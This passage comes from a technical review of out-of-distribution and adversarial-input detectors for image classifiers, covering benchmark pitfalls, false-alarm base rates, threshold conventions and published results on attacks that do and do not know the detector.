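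| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 70.6% | 39.8% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 32.5% | 86.6% | 40.3% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 20.3% | 62.7% | 12.2% |

In the last row, the badly tuned ODIN detected fewer house numbers than the MSP, which has no settings to tune. The table probably exaggerates the effect of leakage, since FGSM images may just be a poor substitute for house numbers. Tuning on another set of unfamiliar photographs, as Liang and colleagues did, is a fairer test. Either way, the figures in the column tuned on SVHN apply to a developer who already has a thousand examples of what the detector will be used on.

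More tuning images of the same kind don't solve this. Liang and colleagues found that ODIN's FPR levelled off at about 1,000 tuning images, so developers need more varied images. A sensible approach is to tune on one kind of OOD image, test on several others and take the worst result seriously. Test data also leaks into the choice of detector when someone tries twenty detectors on the test datasets and reports the best one, even if none of them has settings to tune.

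### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of the attacks but also rejects 5% of the ordinary inputs. That gives 90 true alarms and 49,995 false ones (5% of 999,900). Only about one in 556 of the 50,085 rejected inputs is an attack.

In general, if a share π of all inputs are attacks, and the detector catches a share c of them and rejects a share a of the ordinary inputs, then

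share of alarms that are real = πc / (πc + (1 − π)a)

When attacks are rare, this is roughly πc/a. Raising c from 90% to 100% increases the result only from 0.18% to 0.20%, while cutting a from 5% to 0.5% increases it almost tenfold, provided c stays the same.

Benchmarks hide this problem because they usually contain far more OOD images than a system would meet in practice. Liang and colleagues report a "detection error", which is the average of the share of ID images rejected and the share of OOD images accepted. It treats the two kinds of input as equally common. For their DenseNet on cropped TinyImageNet photographs, the detection error was 19.9% with the MSP and 4.7% with ODIN. If only one input in 10,000 were OOD, both detectors would be wrong on 5.00% of all inputs, since nearly all the mistakes would be false alarms. A detector that accepted everything would be wrong on 0.01%. (The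 area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR, which many papers report, also depends on the mix. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, so an AUPR of 99% on a balanced test says little about a system where attacks are rare.)

### Choosing a threshold that people can live with

For half of the alarms to be real while the detector still catches 90 attacks, it could raise only 90 false alarms among 999,900 ordinary inputs, a rate of 0.009% that few detectors come close to.

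In an invented example, scores follow bell curves, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for ID inputs, and a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2 for the inputs to be caught. The AUROC is 91%, which would count as good in many papers. A threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs catches 75% of the others, but one that rejects 0.009% of ID inputs catches only 35%.

The developer would also struggle to find that threshold. Among 5,000 calibration images, fewer than one on average would fall below it, and getting 100 below it would take over a million images. The developer could extrapolate from a fitted bell curve, but real scores may not follow the curve that far out.

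The usual 5% false-alarm rate is therefore a convention for comparing papers, and a developer has to weigh false alarms against missed attacks instead. Suppose a stricter standard for rejection lowers the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% and the number of attacks caught from 90 to 70. This prevents 39,996 false alarms but lets 20 more attacks through, so it is worthwhile if a missed attack does less harm than about 2,000 false alarms. That is almost certainly true for a photo-sorting app but may not be for a system that checks identities.

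A system has to handle rejected inputs in a way that suits their number. If a person spent 30 seconds on each of the 50,085 inputs in the example, the work would take over 400 hours. The first response should therefore require few resources and be tolerable for an innocent user, such as asking for another photograph or running a slower check. People should review only the inputs that remain after this step.

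If a second check also caught 90% of attacks and rejected 5% of ordinary inputs, and its mistakes were independent of the detector's, people would see 81 attacks among about 2,581 inputs, or 3.1%, up from 0.18%. But two scores computed from the same network will often reject the same difficult images, so the real gain is likely to be smaller. Asking for another photograph also gives an attacker another try. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing, an attacker who made 22 attempts would have a 90% chance of passing at least once.

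Some false alarms are useful, because detectors tend to reject ID images that the classifier is more likely to mislabel. Liang and colleagues set ODIN's threshold to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 images. The DenseNet labelled 98.5% of the accepted images correctly but only about 82% of the rejected ones, so nearly one in five of these false alarms stopped a wrong label.

### Two figures called "FPR at 95%"

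The FPR at 95% defined earlier uses a threshold based on ID images. According to *TriScore*, OpenOOD's software instead sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD images, and its "FPR at 95%" is the share of *ID* images that the detector rejects.

With the invented scores above, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 25% of OOD inputs, while the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs rejects 61% of ID inputs. Both error rates describe the same detector, which has an AUROC of 91%, and a paper could report either one as its FPR at 95%. The two rates agree when both groups of scores have the same bell shape and spread, but that is not a safe assumption.

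Published figures that look comparable can measure different errors. For the MSP on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with close-up textures as OOD data, Sun and colleagues report that 68.0% of textures were accepted, while *TriScore* reports that 60.9% of ImageNet images were rejected. The smaller number is therefore not evidence of a better result.

OpenOOD's convention also gives a detector a different threshold for every OOD dataset. A detector in use has one threshold, which its developer has to set without knowing how unfamiliar inputs will score. Someone planning a deployment therefore needs results at a threshold based on ID data, either published or computed from the raw scores.

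### Results at ImageNet scale

*TriScore* compares its detector with fifteen others on four ImageNet classifiers: two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two vision transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). The near-OOD datasets are SSB-Hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD datasets are iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O. The overall figures average the near-OOD and far-OOD results with equal weight. None of the detectors used OOD images for setup.

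The table uses OpenOOD's convention, so the last three columns give the share of ordinary ImageNet images that each detector rejects in order to catch 95% of OOD images:

| Network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ODIN | AUROC, KNN | ID rejected, MSP | ID rejected, ODIN | ID rejected, KNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 82.1% | 80.6% | 58.6% | 58.2% | 52.5% |
| RegNet | 87.1% | 89.4% | 90.3% | 46.7% | 46.3% | 34.7% |
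| ViT-B/16 | 79.8% | 70.2% | 82.5% | 66.8% | 88.4% | 51.2% |
| Swin-T | 81.5% | 70.7% | 80.5% | 60.1% | 85.6% | 52.9% |

Even the best result here means rejecting about a third of ordinary images. ODIN is slightly better than the MSP on the two convolutional networks and much worse on the two transformers. ODIN's change to the input is probably not the only reason it does worse on the transformers, because the energy score, which does not change the input, also reached only 70.7% on ViT-B/16.

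A detector's performance can vary widely between OOD datasets, which an average doesn't show. On ResNet-50, the MSP and KNN have the same average AUROC of 80.6%, but the MSP is better on near-OOD images (76.0% against 71.1%) and KNN is better on far-OOD images (90.2% against 85.2%). With KNN on RegNet, a threshold that catches 95% of iNaturalist images also rejects 1.8% of ImageNet images, while one that catches 95% of SSB-Hard, whose categories closely resemble ImageNet's, rejects 71.3%.

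Newer detectors can do better, though the best one depends on the network. SCALE, which rescales an input's features before computing the energy score, had the highest AUROC on ResNet-50, at 88.9%, but only 67.0% on ViT-B/16. GEN, which uses a generalised form of entropy, scored highest on RegNet, at 92.8%. CADRef, which compares an input's features with those typical of its predicted class, scored highest on both transformers, at about 85%.

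### How the training recipe changes the ranking

The four networks differ in design, so the table can't isolate the effect of training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) kept the design fixed and tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The recipes included training on adversarial examples, altering the training images, and using longer or more elaborate training schedules. The test images included near-OOD and far-OOD photographs, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic images.

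The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector explained alone. A detector that does well on the standard ResNet-50 may therefore do poorly on a ResNet-50 trained differently.

SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied widely. SCALE and ReAct, which clips unusually high activations, both had their best or nearly best results on the standard network. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers developed such detectors on standard networks and fitted them to those networks' activation patterns. Training recipes that blend images, such as MixUp and CutMix, change those patterns. GRAM, an older detector that uses statistics of the activations at many layers, had steadier results. Its AUROC averaged only 1.7 points lower on the other networks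 than on the standard one.

More accurate classifiers did not reliably give better detectors. Up to the standard network's accuracy of 76.2%, detection tended to improve with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of the networks in this range were trained on adversarial examples, which had lowered their accuracy. Above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08, so weak that accuracy was almost useless for predicting detection, though Krumpl and colleagues describe it as a decline.

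They also split the ID test images by whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. These are AUROCs across the 56 networks:

| Detector | Correctly labelled ID against OOD | Wrongly labelled ID against OOD | Correctly against wrongly labelled ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

On images that the classifier labels correctly, the MSP performs as well as GRAM and KNN. It falls behind overall because it gives low scores to images that the classifier mislabels, and an OOD benchmark counts rejecting them as a mistake. This weakness matters much less to a developer who is happy to reject mislabelled images. If a rejection has to mean that the input is unfamiliar, for example because it triggers the collection of new training data, GRAM or KNN is the better choice.

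Krumpl and colleagues consider the leading detectors on established benchmarks a reasonable choice for a network trained in the standard way. For networks trained with heavier augmentation or regularisation, they recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis distance, or comparing detectors on the network itself. Their main results cover only ResNet-50, although a smaller check on vision transformers gave consistent results. They retuned detectors with adjustable settings for each network, using validation data that included OOD images. A developer who keeps the default settings on an unusual network may therefore see larger drops in performance.

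## Testing against attacks aimed only at the classifier

The easiest attacker to defend against is one who tries to fool the classifier and ignores the detector. To test this case, a developer attacks a set of ID images, scores the attacked images with the finished detector, and measures how well the scores separate them from clean images.

### How far past the boundary the attack goes

Suppose a classifier with the classes cat, truck and dog gives a clean cat photograph the logits (7, 2, 1). To get the label "truck", an attack has to raise the second logit above the first. DeepFool stops almost as soon as this happens, which might leave the logits at (4, 4.1, 1). PGD continues until it runs out of steps and might end at (2, 9, 1).

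| Image | Logits | MSP | Top logit minus mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean photograph | (7, 2, 1) | 0.991 | 3.67 |
| Attack that stops at the boundary | (4, 4.1, 1) | 0.513 | 1.07 |
| Attack that continues | (2, 9, 1) | 0.999 | 5.00 |

An MSP detector with a threshold of 0.9 rejects the second image and accepts the third. Any threshold that accepts the clean photograph also accepts the third image, because this attack has a higher MSP than the photograph.

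ODIN has the same problem. At a high temperature it ranks images by the gap in the last column, which puts the three images in the same order as the MSP does. The maximum logit and the energy score also put them in this order.

ODIN's change to the input doesn't fix this, because it favours the predicted class, which for both attacked images is "truck". It therefore pushes them further the way the attack did, but by much less.

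Feature distance behaves differently. Take the earlier example with two features, where the class means are (0, 0) and (8, 0) and the variances are 4 and 0.25. The boundary between the classes lies where the first feature equals 4. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, about 95% of ordinary images lie within a squared Mahalanobis distance of 6 from their class mean. An attack on an image of the first class could leave its features at any of these points:

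| Features after the attack | MSP | Distance to the nearest class mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (4.1, 0) | 0.55 | 3.8 |
| (8, 0) | 0.9997 | 0 |
| (16, 0) | 1.0000 | 16 |
| (8, 2) | 0.9997 | 16 |

With thresholds of 0.9 for the MSP and 6 for the distance, the first point passes the distance test but fails the MSP test. The last two, (16, 0) and (8, 2), pass the MSP test but fail the distance test. (16, 0) lies far beyond the second class, and at (8, 2) the attack has also changed a feature that hardly varies among ordinary images. Only (8, 0), the exact centre of the wrong class, passes both tests.

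An attacker who ignores the detector has no reason to stop at the centre or leave the other features unchanged. A longer attack should therefore be harder to detect with the softmax score and easier to detect with the Mahalanobis distance. This isn't guaranteed, because a long attack could still end near (8, 0).

### The results from 2018

Lee and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that one detector can catch both unfamiliar and attacked inputs. They compared the full version of their method, with several layers and the change to the input, with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and a combination of kernel density and the MSP.

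All three detectors learned from attacked images. Lee and colleagues used 10% of the test images, along with attacked versions of them, to fit a logistic regression, and measured detection on the other 90%. They either fitted it on the same attack that they tested or always on FGSM. These are the AUROCs for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | Fitted on | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
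| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel density and MSP | same attack | 81.2% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
| LID | same attack | 99.7% | 96.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| Mahalanobis | same attack | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% |
| Kernel density and MSP | FGSM | 83.5% | 16.2% | 76.8% | 56.3% |
| LID | FGSM | 99.7% | 95.4% | 71.9% | 77.5% |
| Mahalanobis | FGSM | 99.9% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 93.9% |

The paper reports the 95.8% figure as two different metrics. The results give it as an AUROC, up from 82.2% for LID. The introduction gives it as the share of Carlini-Wagner examples rejected when the detector accepts 95% of clean images, up from 82.9% for LID. A detector could have the same value for both, but that would be unusual. On SVHN house numbers, the same method had an AUROC of 95.5% but a rejection rate of only 75.8%. The figure is best cited as an AUROC.

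Fitting the Mahalanobis detector on FGSM alone only slightly reduced its performance against BIM and Carlini-Wagner, but lowered its AUROC against DeepFool from 91.6% to 78.1%. The drop against DeepFool varied by classifier, with AUROC falling from 95.7% to 72.2% for a ResNet trained on SVHN but staying at 83.4% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

The AUROC for kernel density and the MSP is 16.2% because FGSM and BIM differ in how confident they leave the classifier. FGSM takes a single step, which often leaves the classifier unsure, so the regression probably learned to treat low confidence as a sign of attack. BIM takes many steps and produces confident mistakes, which this rule rates as less likely to be attacks than clean images.

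The DenseNet results support this explanation. The detector's AUROC against BIM was 96.8% when it was trained on BIM and 3.1% when it was trained on FGSM. These add up to 99.9%, and they would add up to 100% if the two trained detectors ranked the images in exactly opposite orders. A developer could make the detector treat very high confidence as suspicious, but it would then reject the most confident clean images and accept attacks that stop at the decision boundary.

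### Sixteen detectors without attack training

Lorenz and colleagues tested sixteen post-hoc detectors without fitting them to attacked images, which is closer to how most developers would use them. The attacks were FGSM, DeepFool, PGD and a masked version of PGD that changes only a randomly placed patch of the image. The patch has no perturbation budget, so the change is visible. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets.

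These are the AUROCs of six of the detectors for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Detector | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD | Masked PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 70.5% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 22.2% |
| ODIN | 72.6% | 65.5% | 0.9% | 15.9% |
| Energy | 74.4% | 63.8% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| KNN | 68.4% | 58.1% | 55.7% | 48.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 52.9% | 49.2% | 99.95% | 90.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 73.3% | 65.1% | 95.2% | 51.0% |

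The results match the two-feature example. The MSP, ODIN and the energy score do better than chance against DeepFool, but they rate almost every PGD image as more in-distribution than a clean one. The Mahalanobis distance detects PGD images almost perfectly but does no better than chance against DeepFool.

Averaging across a row would hide this, and the worst case matters because an attacker can choose the attack. If each of the sixteen detectors is scored on whichever of the four attacks it detects worst, the relative Mahalanobis distance does best, with an AUROC of 51.0%. Lorenz and colleagues accordingly call the performance of all sixteen inadequate and credit only the two Mahalanobis detectors with partial success.

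The relative distance was much worse than the plain distance at detecting masked PGD. A visible patch may push the features away from every class, in which case subtracting the distance to the overall mean would remove most of the signal.

The MSP's AUROC against DeepFool was 86.9% on CIFAR-10 but only 65.9% on CIFAR-100 and 60.8% on ImageNet. A likely reason is that the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers were less accurate, at about 77% and 76%, compared with 95.3% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. A less accurate classifier tends to be less confident on clean images, so an attacked image with an MSP of about 50% stands out less.

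Lorenz and colleagues also report results for Swin-T, a vision transformer, but these match, to two decimal places, their results for a ResNet-18 trained on a 200-class version of ImageNet. One set is probably a copying error, so neither is safe to rely on.

### What explains the drop from 2018

The table below shows how much the Mahalanobis results depend on the test. The first two columns of figures come from Lee and colleagues, and the last two from Lorenz and colleagues. BIM and PGD share a row because both repeat the FGSM step.

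| Attack | 2018, fitted on the same attack | 2018, fitted on FGSM | 2024, CIFAR-10 | 2024, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 99.9% | 99.9% | 79.2% | 52.9% |
| BIM or PGD | 99.6% | 98.9% | 84.5% | 99.95% |
| DeepFool | 91.6% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 49.2% |

Training on the attack seems to account for most of the difference on CIFAR-10. Against DeepFool, the 2018 detector trained only on FGSM did about as well as the 2024 detector trained on no attacks (78.1% and 79.6%). Against FGSM, the detectors trained on it were about 20 points ahead. Failed attacks may explain part of that gap. FGSM fooled Lorenz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier on only 59% of images, and if they kept the failed attacks in the test, these would have lowered the AUROC.

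Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet lowered the AUROC by 26 points against FGSM and 30 points against DeepFool, but raised it by 15 points against PGD. Image size may explain the rise against PGD. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values, so changing each by 4/255 gives a total change with an L2 length of 6.1, compared with 1.74 for the CIFAR budget of 8/255. PGD uses the whole budget, so it can push the features much further on ImageNet. But FGSM also uses the whole budget, and the AUROC against it fell, so image size is not the whole explanation.

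Lee and colleagues also combined several layers, which most later tests did not. When they scored each block of a DenseNet separately, earlier blocks often detected DeepFool examples better than the final one. An attack that stops at the decision boundary may be easier to detect in the early layers, before the network has reduced the image to what matters for its label. But the best layer differs between attacks and datasets, and they learned the layer weights from attacked images. A developer without such images would have to choose the weights some other way.

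### How TriScore combines three scores

Since each score misses a different kind of attack, combining several may help. *TriScore* proposes a detector of the same name that combines three scores from one classifier and needs no OOD or attacked images. For all three scores, a high value means the input is unfamiliar.

The first is the energy score, computed after subtracting each class's average logit.

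The second, the *boundary probe*, estimates how easily the label could change. It starts from the margin Δ, the top logit minus the average of the next four. It then computes the gradient g of this margin with respect to the features and divides:

distance to the boundary ≈ Δ / ‖g‖

If the margin is 6 and the gradient has length 2, the features have to move about 3 before the margin disappears. With the same margin and a gradient of length 12, they have to move only 0.5. The final score is −log(Δ² / ‖g‖²), which is high when the boundary is close. An attack that stops just past the boundary should therefore get a high score.

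The third score measures *consistency*. The detector runs the classifier on a mirrored copy of the image and on a copy cropped to 90% and enlarged again. It compares the softmax probabilities for each copy with those for the original, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. An attack designed for one arrangement of pixels may lose some of its effect when the pixels move. This check doesn't suit images whose meaning changes when mirrored, such as photographs of text.

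To combine the scores, the detector works as follows:

1. It converts each score to a standard scale by subtracting its mean on ID images and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. It measures how far each score exceeds a cut-off, which is the 90th percentile on ID images for energy and the 70th for the other two. A score below its cut-off counts as zero excess.
3. It gives each score a weight proportional to exp(excess / 0.6), scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
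4. It adds up the weighted scores.

Suppose the standardised scores for energy, boundary and consistency are 0.2, 3.0 and 0.5, and only the boundary score exceeds its cut-off, by 2.5. The boundary score then gets 97% of the weight, and the combined score is 2.92. A plain average would be 1.23, because the two lower scores would count as much as the boundary score. If no score exceeds its cut-off, all three get equal weight.

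The detector runs the classifier three times per image and computes three gradients, though only back to a late layer. In a timing test on CIFAR-10, it took 65 seconds, compared with 26 for the MSP and 380 for KNN.

### TriScore against ten attacks

*TriScore* compares the same sixteen detectors and four ImageNet classifiers as in its ordinary OOD test. The ten attacks include FGSM, BIM, PGD, masked PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack. They also include Square, which makes random changes and uses only the classifier's outputs. The budget is 4/255 for the attacks limited in L∞. These are the average AUROCs for seven of the detectors:

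| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 59.6% | 61.4% | 58.4% | 60.0% |
| ODIN | 47.8% | 63.9% | 55.9% | 54.0% |
| Energy | 54.6% | 70.3% | 59.6% | 59.4% |
| KNN | 58.0% | 58.9% | 55.0% | 59.2% |
| GEN | 55.5% | 70.2% | 62.0% | 65.4% |
| PRO | 60.4% | 71.1% | 59.4% | 63.2% |
| TriScore | 62.1% | 72.0% | 63.1% | 65.9% |

PRO searches for small changes to each image that lower the detector's unfamiliarity score, and uses the lowest score it finds. TriScore has the highest average on all four networks, but it leads the next-best detector by at most 1.7 points. The averages also count one attack nearly twice, because AutoAttack begins with APGD-CE, which is also listed separately, and the AUROCs for the two hardly differ.

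A detector with an AUROC in the sixties gives little protection. With a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images, TriScore caught 13.2% of attacked images on ResNet-50, 10.5% on RegNet, 6.4% on ViT-B/16 and 6.8% on Swin-T. Rejecting 5% of images at random would have caught about 5% of the attacked ones.

Much of the benefit comes from combining scores at all rather than from these three in particular. Combining GEN, KNN and the MSP by their ranks averaged 66.8% across the four networks, against 65.8% for TriScore, though it requires storing the features of the training images. On ResNet-50, the consistency score alone did better than the full combination, averaging between 63% and 66% depending on which of the paper's tables is used.

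### When two tests of the same attack disagree

Both Lorenz and colleagues and *TriScore* tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and both used a budget of 4/255 for FGSM and PGD. Their results for the MSP agree closely on two attacks and differ hugely on the third:

| Attack | AUROC of the MSP, 2024 | AUROC of the MSP, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 70.5% | 70.9% |
| DeepFool | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| PGD | 4.1% | 57.4% |

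The classifiers and the MSP code must therefore be much alike, and the PGD attacks must differ. The number and size of a PGD attack's steps, as well as its budget, determine how far it pushes images past the decision boundary. In *TriScore*, a version with 100 steps lowered ODIN's AUROC from 40.4% to 33.8%. If the 2026 version of PGD left most images near the boundary, that would explain why its result is so close to DeepFool's. Failed attacks could have a similar effect if they lowered the classifier's confidence without changing its label.

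Another result in *TriScore* suggests that the attacks in its main test were unusually mild. In a separate experiment, a 40-step PGD attack on the classifier alone left 77.0% of images both misclassified and accepted on ResNet-50, but only 16.3% on Swin-T. Such an attack normally fools the classifier on almost every image. If it did so here, the detector must have rejected over 80% of the attacked images on Swin-T, compared with 6.8% across the ten attacks in the main test. The networks also rank differently, since Swin-T was one of the two hardest to protect in the main test.

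A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by running the test as follows:

1. Choose ID test images that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Attack them with at least one method that stops at the boundary, such as DeepFool, and one that uses its whole budget, such as PGD with 40 or more steps. Lorenz and colleagues advise against relying on FGSM, because a single step makes it a weak attack.
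3. Save the attacked images in the format that the deployed system will receive, and run the classifier on the saved files. Most formats store whole brightness levels, so a change of less than half a level disappears, which can undo an attack that makes the smallest possible change.
4. Remove the images that no longer fool the classifier, and report how many there were.
5. Score the rest at the threshold chosen from clean data, and report each attack separately.

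Repeating step 2 with more PGD steps is a useful check. If the results keep changing, the attack had not finished.

### Are attacked images outliers?

Using an out-of-distribution detector against attacks assumes that attacked images are outliers. The best evidence for this is that the Mahalanobis distance detected PGD attacks on ImageNet with an AUROC of 99.95%. Further support comes from Kamoi and Kobayashi, who found extra variation in FGSM examples, and from Ma and colleagues, who found higher LID in attacked images.

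But on the same PGD attack that the Mahalanobis distance detected reliably, the MSP had an AUROC of 4.1% and KNN had 55.7%. The attacked images looked very unusual by Mahalanobis distance, more typical than clean images by MSP, and about as typical as clean images by KNN. Whether an attacked image counts as an outlier therefore depends on the score as well as the image.

The two distances may differ because only the Mahalanobis distance magnifies changes along directions in which clean images barely vary. If an attack moves a cat image's features close to those of real trucks but also shifts them slightly along many of these directions, the Mahalanobis distance will be large, but the KNN distance will be about the same as for a clean image.

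Attacks that stop at the decision boundary, such as DeepFool, produce much less unusual examples. The Mahalanobis distance did no better than guessing at detecting DeepFool examples on ImageNet. Lorenz and colleagues found something similar when they compared heatmaps of the image regions that contributed most to the classifier's label. Attacks generally shifted these regions, but DeepFool left the heatmaps of many images nearly unchanged.

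Their definitions are also hard to reconcile with the assumption. They describe attacked ID images as altered versions of ID data rather than data from a completely different distribution, and their formal definition treats an image and its attacked version as both ID or both OOD. By that definition, a perfect OOD detector would accept an attacked ID image, but their test counts this as a failure. Yet they also cite studies that found large differences between the distributions of clean and attacked images. These positions are compatible if attacks leave statistical traces without changing what an image depicts, but a detector would then have to look for those traces rather than for unfamiliar content.

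Some misleading images have no such traces. Classifiers also make mistakes on the *data manifold*, the set of all plausible images. Lorenz and colleagues' ResNet-50 mislabelled about 24% of clean ImageNet test images, all of which are in-distribution.

Mistakes of this kind can also lie close to images that the classifier gets right. *TriScore* reports that mirroring changed ResNet-50's label for 10.0% of clean ImageNet images, and a slight crop changed it for 13.7%. When the predicted label changes but the correct label does not, the classifier must be wrong about at least one of the two versions, even though both are ordinary photographs.

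Mirroring changes pixels by more than the usual L∞ budgets allow, but many real attackers have no such limit. They can take another photograph from a slightly different angle, or search for a misleading image by adjusting the settings of an image generator instead of individual pixels. If the result is a typical photograph that the classifier misclassifies, a detector can reject it only by also rejecting similar clean photographs.

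## Testing against attackers who know the detector

The Mahalanobis distance had the best result against attacks that ignore the detector, with an AUROC of 99.95% for PGD on ImageNet. A real attacker may take the detector into account, since papers describe their detectors in full and many release the code. Hiding the choice of detector would not help much, because developers tend to pick from a short list of standard scores. An attacker can guess which score is used or try to evade several at once.

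A detector meant as a defence must be tested against *adaptive* attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines these as attacks built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. Only the stated limits, such as the perturbation budget, restrict the attacker. If the developer changes the detector, the new version must be tested with a new attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) accepts tests with non-adaptive attacks as necessary but calls them "of very limited utility".

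### What the attacker has to achieve

For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for an image x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, argmax z(x′) ≠ y and s(x′) ≥ τ

To succeed, an attack must make only a small change to the image, cause the classifier to mislabel it, and produce a score high enough for the detector to accept it. An evaluator should report the attack's *joint success rate*, the share of images for which it meets all three conditions.

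The detector has to accept most ordinary images of every class, so the set of features it accepts can't be small. In the two-feature example from the previous section, the wrong class has its mean at (8, 0). An image gets that label and passes both the MSP test and the distance test if its first feature is between about 5.1 and 12.9 and its second is close enough to zero. About nine in ten ordinary images of that class lie in this region, and an attacker can aim for any point in it.

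An attacker can use the detector's gradient to compute which small change to each pixel would raise the score, because the MSP, the energy score and the feature distances are all differentiable functions of the pixels. ODIN and the full Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues change their inputs in the same way. An attacker with the usual limit of 8/255 can change each pixel value by more than 20 times as much as ODIN often did.

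An attacker can also make the altered cat image's features match those of a real truck photograph. If the match were exact, the two images would have the same logits, MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance, since all of these depend only on the features, and no threshold could separate them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that matching features defeats many detectors. If a detector uses several layers, the attacker must match the features at each one, which is harder but may still be possible.

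None of this guarantees that an attack will succeed within a particular budget. Success depends on how far a small change to the pixels can move the features, which has to be measured.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner carried out the best-known measurements in 2017. They took ten detectors from seven papers and tested them on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs or both, against attackers with no, partial and full knowledge:

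1. For the attacker with no knowledge, they ran their own strong attack on the classifier and checked whether the detector caught the results.
2. For the attacker with full knowledge, they wrote a new objective for each detector that rewarded fooling it and the classifier together. They then measured how much larger the change to the image had to be.
3. For the attacker with partial knowledge, they trained a substitute on separate data, attacked that, and checked whether the results also fooled the original.

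Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against the attacker with no knowledge of the detector. One of them, a second network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of examples from their own attack, but it also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

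All ten failed against the attacker with full knowledge. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. These are some of the average L2 changes the attacks needed:

| Detector | Dataset | Without the detector | With the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
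| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Random dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The CIFAR-10 changes remained invisible. Those of 3.68 and 3.81 on MNIST were large enough for people to begin to notice.

One of the failures is directly relevant to the Mahalanobis distance. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial digits varied unusually in the directions where ordinary digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this and traced it to the border of MNIST images, where the pixels are almost always black and the attacks had changed them slightly. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference disappeared on them. Even on MNIST, an attack that made no changes in those directions still fooled the classifier and evaded the detector.

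The Mahalanobis distance also relies on low-variance directions, but in feature space rather than pixel space. Its success against PGD shows that PGD disturbs these directions, but other attacks may not.

Carlini and Wagner's tests of the dropout detector show how easily an evaluator can stop too soon. The detector runs the classifier many times, switching off random units each time, and rejects the image if the outputs vary too much. It still caught 60% of the images from their first adaptive attack, because the values of the attack's objective varied so widely that gradient descent worked poorly. With a better objective, 98% of the attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10 they had to change the images about five times as much as usual, but the changes were still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

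### Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality

Kernel density is a feature-space score, like those covered earlier. It is high when many training images of the predicted class have features similar to the input's.

On CIFAR-10, the density-based detector failed even against attacks that were not designed to evade it. In 80% of cases, the attacked image had a higher density than the original, so the detector scored it as more typical of the training data. On MNIST, the detector did catch attacks that were not designed to evade it.

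Carlini and Wagner evaded the density-based detector on MNIST in two stages. They first made an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually caught. They then continued from that image, adding a penalty to the objective whenever the density was below the median for training images. This raised the average change to the image from 2.05 to 3.81. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images is much easier to pass than the median, so 3.81 may overstate how much change an attacker needs.

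The attacker did not need the detector's data either. In the full-knowledge attack, the attacker estimated the density from 100 random training images, less than 5% of the total. In the partial-knowledge test, the defender kept 95% of the training data and the attacker had the other 5%. The attack still succeeded without changing the images any more than before.

Carlini and Wagner suggest that the detector does better on MNIST because it is effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier applied to features, and earlier work had found that a very similar classifier resists attacks on digits. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that this advantage does not carry over to photographs.

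In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* circumvented local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) using attacks that made the classifier highly confident in the wrong label. LID also failed against examples made with a different network. Neither failure required an attack on the LID score itself.

### The Mahalanobis distance against an attacker who knows it

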